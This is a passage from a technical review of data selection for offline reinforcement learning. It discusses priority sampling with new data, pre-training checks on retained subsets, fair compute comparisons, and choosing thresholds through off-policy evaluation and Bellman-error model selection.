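The whole-trace version keeps 95.4% of the full pool's success on ALFWorld and 96.5% of its accuracy on GSM8K. Selecting separate steps lowers success and accuracy by 5.8 and 2.7 percentage points. Absolute accuracy on GSM8K is low, though, so the result doesn't show that the method would preserve high accuracy. Cui and colleagues report 85.9% on the same test for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although that model is specialised in mathematics.

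### Combining an old log with new data

If the learner can also collect new data, its own recent experience shows which parts of an old log are relevant. Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Aligned Active Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, draw half of every training batch from the log and half from new experience. They sample a logged transition with a priority of

$$\frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}\,\exp\!\big(\xi A(s,a)\big),$$

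where $d^{\text{on}}$ is the frequency of the pair in the new data and $\xi$ controls the weight on the advantage. A network learns the density ratio from samples of the two datasets, so the method doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities. The advantage comes from ten Q-networks, and the method subtracts a multiple of their disagreement to avoid favouring overestimates.

In the example, suppose the new policy initially matches the collectors' policy from A. The density ratio is then 0 for H-go and 1.6 for every other pair, because H makes up 37% of the log but never occurs in the new data. This ratio removes H but doesn't distinguish good routes from bad ones. With $\xi = 1$, the advantage makes each A-right transition about 9.5 times as likely to enter a batch as an A-left transition.

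As the policy improves, the new data move towards the optimal path. If the policy becomes optimal and the new data come only from that policy, its actions have zero advantage and the priorities equal the visitation ratios. The method can therefore approach these ratios, which an analyst with only a log has to estimate from flow constraints.

In simulated tasks with 250,000 steps of new experience, the method did better than sampling both datasets uniformly, and the gap was largest on tasks with a robot hand. Removing the density ratio lowered performance on a simulated humanoid, and removing the advantage lowered it on a hammering task. The effective number of logged transitions fell from about 1 million to 50,000 during training. The method doesn't delete any transitions, so one that is irrelevant now can be used again when the policy changes. It samples uniformly for the first quarter of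 training, while its estimates are still poor.

### What carries over from control benchmarks

Several findings from simulated control also hold for robot demonstrations and language-model traces. Choosing the highest-scoring pieces one by one still makes the selected data repetitive. When Lee and colleagues selected separate moments instead of whole demonstrations, the selection had too many grasps and too few approaches, and the policy did worse. Rescoring still helps, and five rounds of CODS beat one by 8.2 percentage points on ALFWorld and 3.1 on GSM8K, compared with 11.2 in the control tasks.

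Methods that rely on different routes meeting at the same state are harder to apply to language-model traces. The state in a trace is all the preceding text, so only one sequence of steps leads to it. The visitation ratio is then the product of the action ratios along that sequence, and it can grow as quickly as the weights on whole trajectories do in control tasks. Flow constraints can prevent this growth when routes merge, but not when each state has only one route to it. Two traces also never share a state after they diverge, so a value-based learner can stitch them together only if its network generalises across different texts that describe the same situation.

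None of these studies estimates the optimal policy's visitation ratio for robot demonstrations or written traces. Lee and colleagues used behavioural cloning with at most 200 demonstrations per experiment, and most of the failures in their data were deliberate. Cui and colleagues tested only mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The whole-trace version of CODS has results for only one model, which generated its own training traces, so they were already close to what it would write. Traces from a different model or from people, which would create a larger shift, have not been tested.

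## Testing a retained subset

Some faults in a subset are visible before training a policy on it, but others appear only in the policy's return, which is hard to measure without access to the environment.

### Four checks before training

The first check is whether the subset contains the states where the task starts. Filters that keep the ends of good episodes but drop their beginnings fail this check. In the example, the 40 transitions with the highest Q-values are 37 H-go and three C-go, so no transitions from A remain. A random sample of 40 would contain about 12 transitions from A.

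The analyst needs a list of the actual starting states, as when estimating visitation ratios. Without it, H would count as a start and the subset would pass the test. When states are continuous, the analyst can measure the distance from each known start to the nearest kept state and compare it with the distance to the nearest state in the full log.

The next check is the share of kept transitions, excluding those that end an episode, whose successor is also in the subset. A low share means the subset is fragmented, which harms a value-based learner but not behaviour cloning. This check can't replace the first, because the top 40 transitions all end their episodes and so can't fail it.

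The result also depends on what counts as a successor. Keeping the best logged action in each state leaves 73 transitions, nine of which don't end an episode. All nine lead to a state where some kept transition starts, but only six still have their own next step from the log, because the filter removed B-stop from three episodes. Counting only transitions that keep their own next step is more practical with continuous states, where nothing repeats exactly. As a baseline, in a random tenth of a log with long episodes, about 10% of transitions keep theirs.

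Counting the distinct trajectories shows whether a few episodes supply most of the data. The top 40 come from 40 of the 67 episodes, but only three of those episodes started at A, and the subset keeps only the last step of those three. It therefore helps to count episodes by starting state and note how much of each episode remains. For weighted data, the effective sample size serves a similar purpose.

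Finally, the analyst can repeat the selection with another seed or a slightly different threshold and measure how much the two subsets overlap. Their *Jaccard overlap* is the number of transitions in both divided by the number in either. Two random subsets that each hold a tenth of the log have an overlap of about 0.05. The CODS subsets of Shihab and colleagues have overlaps of 0.36 to 0.47, but their scores varied little between seeds, so a moderate overlap need not be a fault. When the random starting set shrank from 2% to 0.5% of the log, the overlap fell from 0.43 to 0.29, and the score fell from 96.6% to 93.1% of the full-pool score.

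Subsets with a high overlap can still differ in an important way. In the example, the top 40 and the top 49 have an overlap of 0.82, but only the top 49 contains any transitions from A. The first three checks therefore need repeating at each threshold.

### Comparisons after training

Comparing the retained subset with a random subset of the same size shows whether the selection rule helps, and comparing it with the full data shows how the deletions affect performance. In the relabelled example, a clone trained on 40 random transitions does almost as well as one trained on all 100, while a clone trained on the top 40 does far worse. Most of the log is unnecessary in that example, but the filter removed transitions that the clone needed.

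The random subset should differ from the filtered one only in which data it contains. If the filter keeps whole trajectories, the random subset should too, and if the filtered data have relabelled actions, so should the random subset. Tuning must also be equal across the datasets being compared. Omi and colleagues found that the choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. They suggest 25 to 50 tuning trials as a practical compromise. Someone who tunes the learner on the subset but uses default settings on the full log may mistake the benefit of tuning for a benefit of selection.

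The choice of test logs also matters. Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 10 to 15 datasets from a set of 57 continuous-control datasets. About 20% to 25% of the time, the algorithm that did best on the group was not the one that did best on the full set. They compared learning algorithms rather than filters, but a filter's lead on nine locomotion logs could depend just as much on which logs were chosen.

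Selection and training each have their own randomness. Shihab and colleagues made five selections for each combination of log and learner, and trained three policies on each selection. In a study of four combinations, they attributed 71% of the variance in scores to the combination, 17% to the selection seed and 12% to the training seed. With $S$ selections and $T$ training runs on each, the variance of the average score is proportional to

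$$\frac{17}{S} + \frac{12}{ST}.$$

Five selections with three training runs each give a mean with a variance of 4.2, while one selection with 15 runs gives a variance of 17.8. Both designs train 15 policies, but the standard error is about twice as large with a single selection. Repeating only the training can make a selection that did well by chance look reliable.

### Equal updates, equal passes and equal hours

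An experiment that compares a learner trained on a small subset with one trained on the full data can match their number of updates, passes through their own data, or computing time, but each choice can make the subset look better than it is.

If the number of updates stays the same, the learner sees each kept transition far more often. A million updates with batches of 256 make about 280 passes through 900,000 transitions, but 2,560 passes through 100,000. This comparison measures how good a policy the subset can produce, but training takes almost as long.

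If both learners make the same number of passes over their data, the one trained on the subset does about a ninth as many updates. Any subset of that size, including a random one, gives the same reduction. Fewer updates could also help a learner whose performance collapses during long training, but that benefit would come from stopping early rather than from the choice of data.

Comparing learners after equal hours can overstate the subset's relative performance if the time limit stops the full-data learner before it converges. The result also depends on how many training runs the selection time is divided among. On Walker2d's medium log with TD3+BC, CODS retained 93.8% of the full-pool score with equal updates, 90.3% with equal passes and 95.1% with equal hours, with the selection time divided among 20 runs in the equal-hours comparison.

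### Counting the cost of selection

The table gives Shihab and colleagues' times, in hours, for that log with an equal number of passes. The random subset takes as long to train on as the other subsets but requires no selection time.

| Training data | Selection | Total for 1 run | Total for 2 runs | Total for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 36.0 |
| Random tenth | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
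| CODS | 3.0 | 3.18 | 3.36 | 6.6 |
| ReDOR | 4.5 | 4.68 | 4.86 | 8.1 |

With two or more runs, CODS takes less total time than training on the full pool, but it never takes less than random choice. Over 20 runs it averages 0.33 hours per run, which is enough time to train on a random 18% of the log. An equal-time comparison should therefore include a random subset of that size. Reusing the CODS subset is plausible when the runs are part of a search for good settings. Across 20 settings, the rankings on the CODS subset and on the full pool had a correlation of 0.89 and shared four of their top five settings.

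Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, applied this accounting to 11 selection methods and 1,674 training runs. They set eight time budgets on each of two datasets and let every method use its best combination of subset size and training length. Random sampling or training on the full data performed best at all 16 budgets. One method, Herding, spent between 95% and almost 100% of its selection time scanning the full dataset, so choosing a smaller subset hardly reduced that time.

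On the Tiny ImageNet dataset, using Herding to choose a tenth of the data gave 3.91 percentage points more accuracy than choosing a tenth at random, but took 2.65 times as long. A random 14% would have matched that accuracy, and a random 30% would have taken the same time.

All of these datasets were for image classification, where each example has its own label and no example leads to another. The results therefore don't show that selection isn't worth the effort in offline reinforcement learning. The low AntMaze scores of random subsets suggest that losing a few connecting transitions can ruin a policy.

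Liu and Han also corrected nine faults in DeepCore, a widely used selection library. Its version of Herding chose the farthest example at each step instead of the nearest, and fixing this raised accuracy on one test from 66.4% to 72.2%. Lei, Cheng and Tao also used a selection library in their comparison on relabelled locomotion logs, where Herding came last, so that result is worth checking for the same fault.

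Selection can also use information from data that it then discards. The labels in Stepwise Dual Ranking, for example, come from a policy trained on the full log. If a policy cloned from 1,024 of those labelled examples performs well, that doesn't show that 1,024 logged transitions would have been enough to learn the original policy.

### Choosing a threshold without the environment

To choose between keeping 10% and 30% of a log, an analyst can train a policy on each subset and compare the two policies' returns. Without access to the environment, the analyst must estimate those returns with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data that another policy collected. These estimates are subject to the same distribution shift as the learning problem, so the further a filter moves the policy from the behaviour that produced the log, the less data there may be to evaluate it.

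*Fitted Q-evaluation* is a common method. For a candidate policy $\pi$, it repeatedly solves

$$\min_Q \sum_i \left(Q(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma\,\bar Q(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))\right)^2,$$

where $\bar Q$ is the previous estimate. It then averages $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the task's starting states. Unlike Q-learning, it uses the candidate's action at the next state instead of the highest-valued one, but the log may still lack that action.

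The evaluation should use unfiltered data. For example, the clone trained on the top 40 chooses at random at A and B. Averaging its Q-values over the 40 kept states gives 11.85, and averaging them over the first states of all episodes in the full log gives 7.9. Evaluating the clone at the true start state, A, gives the correct value of 2.9. Setting aside some whole trajectories before selection also keeps training data out of the evaluation.

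Fitted Q-evaluation has its own settings, such as network size and learning rate. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation, since tuning the learner first requires tuning the evaluator. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the standard settings for such estimators came from online tuning. On five D4RL datasets, its own offline tuning method, TOReL, matched or beat fitted Q-evaluation and three other estimators. However, Omi and colleagues cite an early study by Paine and colleagues, covering 2,560 policies, in which fitted Q-evaluation could often rank the policies without new trials.

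### Selection by Bellman error

Another approach is to choose the Q-function with the smallest Bellman error on held-out data. It suits value-based learners, but a clone has no Q-function to score. Besides the cancelling errors that can make a wrong Q-function look consistent, random outcomes create a bias. The average squared error on single transitions equals the true squared Bellman error plus

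$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \,\middle|\, s,a\right)\right],$$

and this extra term depends on the Q-function under test.

Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of two others, each with a single action that ends the episode. The reward is 0 in one and 20 in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct Q-values are 9 for the first state and 0 and 20 for the other two. Over many complete episodes, these values have a mean squared temporal-difference error of 40.5, all of it due to the random transition. Changing the last two values to 4.5 and 15.5 makes them wrong but lowers the error to 22.4, so choosing the Q-values with the lowest error would favour the wrong ones.

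*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) removes most of this bias by fitting a regression model to each candidate's backup targets. The model estimates the average target for each state and action, and the analyst can tune it using ordinary prediction error on held-out data. The method performed well on Atari games but has limited use with continuous actions.

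The guarantee also requires the data to include every state-action pair. If the rarest pair makes up a fraction $\psi$ of the data, the bound on the lost return is the sum of the estimated root-mean-square Bellman error and the error in that estimate, multiplied by $2/(\psi(1-\gamma)^2)$. This multiplier is about 6,700 for the full example log. For the top 40, $\psi$ is zero, so there is no guarantee.

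Zhang and Jiang avoid the extra regression by comparing candidate Q-functions two at a time. For each comparison, they group logged state-action pairs that have similar values under both functions, then average the backup targets within each group. They score each candidate by its worst result against any other. On Atari, this method sometimes needed a twentieth of the data that fitted Q-evaluation used. It worked less well with continuous actions, where the learned Q-functions were often poor.

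### Recent results on off-policy evaluation

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, address the tuning of fitted Q-evaluation. For one policy, they compare several fitted Q-functions in pairs. They multiply each Q-function's error on a held-out transition by the difference between the two Q-functions there, then average the products. Chance variation in the outcomes averages out because nothing is squared. After subtracting a penalty from each score, they choose the Q-function with the smallest worst score.

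On Hopper, the average error in the estimated return was 1.78 with this method and 6.75 with squared error on single transitions. With poor coverage, the errors rose to 5.26 and 12.02. Weighting the data by estimated visitation ratios made almost no difference under poor coverage, but it helped in separate tests where about a tenth of the logged trajectories came from the policy under evaluation.

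On a harder benchmark, which combined D4RL logs with separately trained policies for four robots, the average error was about 0.6 of the range between the best and worst policies' returns. Always guessing the middle of that range would be off by at most 0.5. The rankings may be better than this suggests, because an error shared by all the policies wouldn't change their order, but the estimates are too inaccurate to certify that a policy meets a threshold. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes a related tournament, which had nearly the same error. Its guarantee also depends on a form of coverage.

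Simpler rules have similar problems. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bus control, chooses settings by the average Q-value at the end of training. This can favour settings that overestimate Q-values, even when every candidate uses the same log. The rule works even less well for comparing filters, because filtering directly changes the average. In the example, the average exact Q-value rises from 6.4 for the full log to 11.85 for the top 40 and 12 for the top 37, so the rule would choose the strictest filter.

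*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses the nearest logged transitions as a simulator to choose settings for agents that will later learn online. Such a simulator is likely to be least accurate where the log has little data.

### Thresholds tuned on environment returns

Many published results avoid this problem by measuring returns in the environment. Omi and colleagues tuned the cut-off for their filtered cloning method between 0 and 90%, along with its other settings. They ran 200 trials per dataset and tested each policy for 100 episodes, a total of 20,000 episodes per dataset. For comparison, D4RL's Hopper medium-replay log has 2,041 episodes. The method's first place on Atari therefore doesn't show how well it would perform with a cut-off chosen offline.

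Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, criticise the field for extensive and undocumented tuning of this kind. They propose reporting performance against the number of trial episodes. In their procedure, an algorithm chooses among eight trained policies by running one episode at a time, favouring policies that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The eight policies could each be trained with a different filter threshold. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the same episodes could be used to improve a policy instead of evaluating the candidates.

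If no trials are possible, an analyst can take the threshold from similar tasks where trials were possible. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one set of settings for each group of tasks, because tuning on each dataset gives an overly optimistic picture of offline performance. Omi and colleagues took the median of the best settings from other tasks and tested it on 25 new tasks. The average over the middle half of scores was 0.47 with a library's defaults, 0.70 with the median settings and 0.93 after full tuning. They didn't test filtered cloning this way, and its threshold may transfer less well than a learning rate, because the best percentage to keep depends on how many good episodes a log contains.
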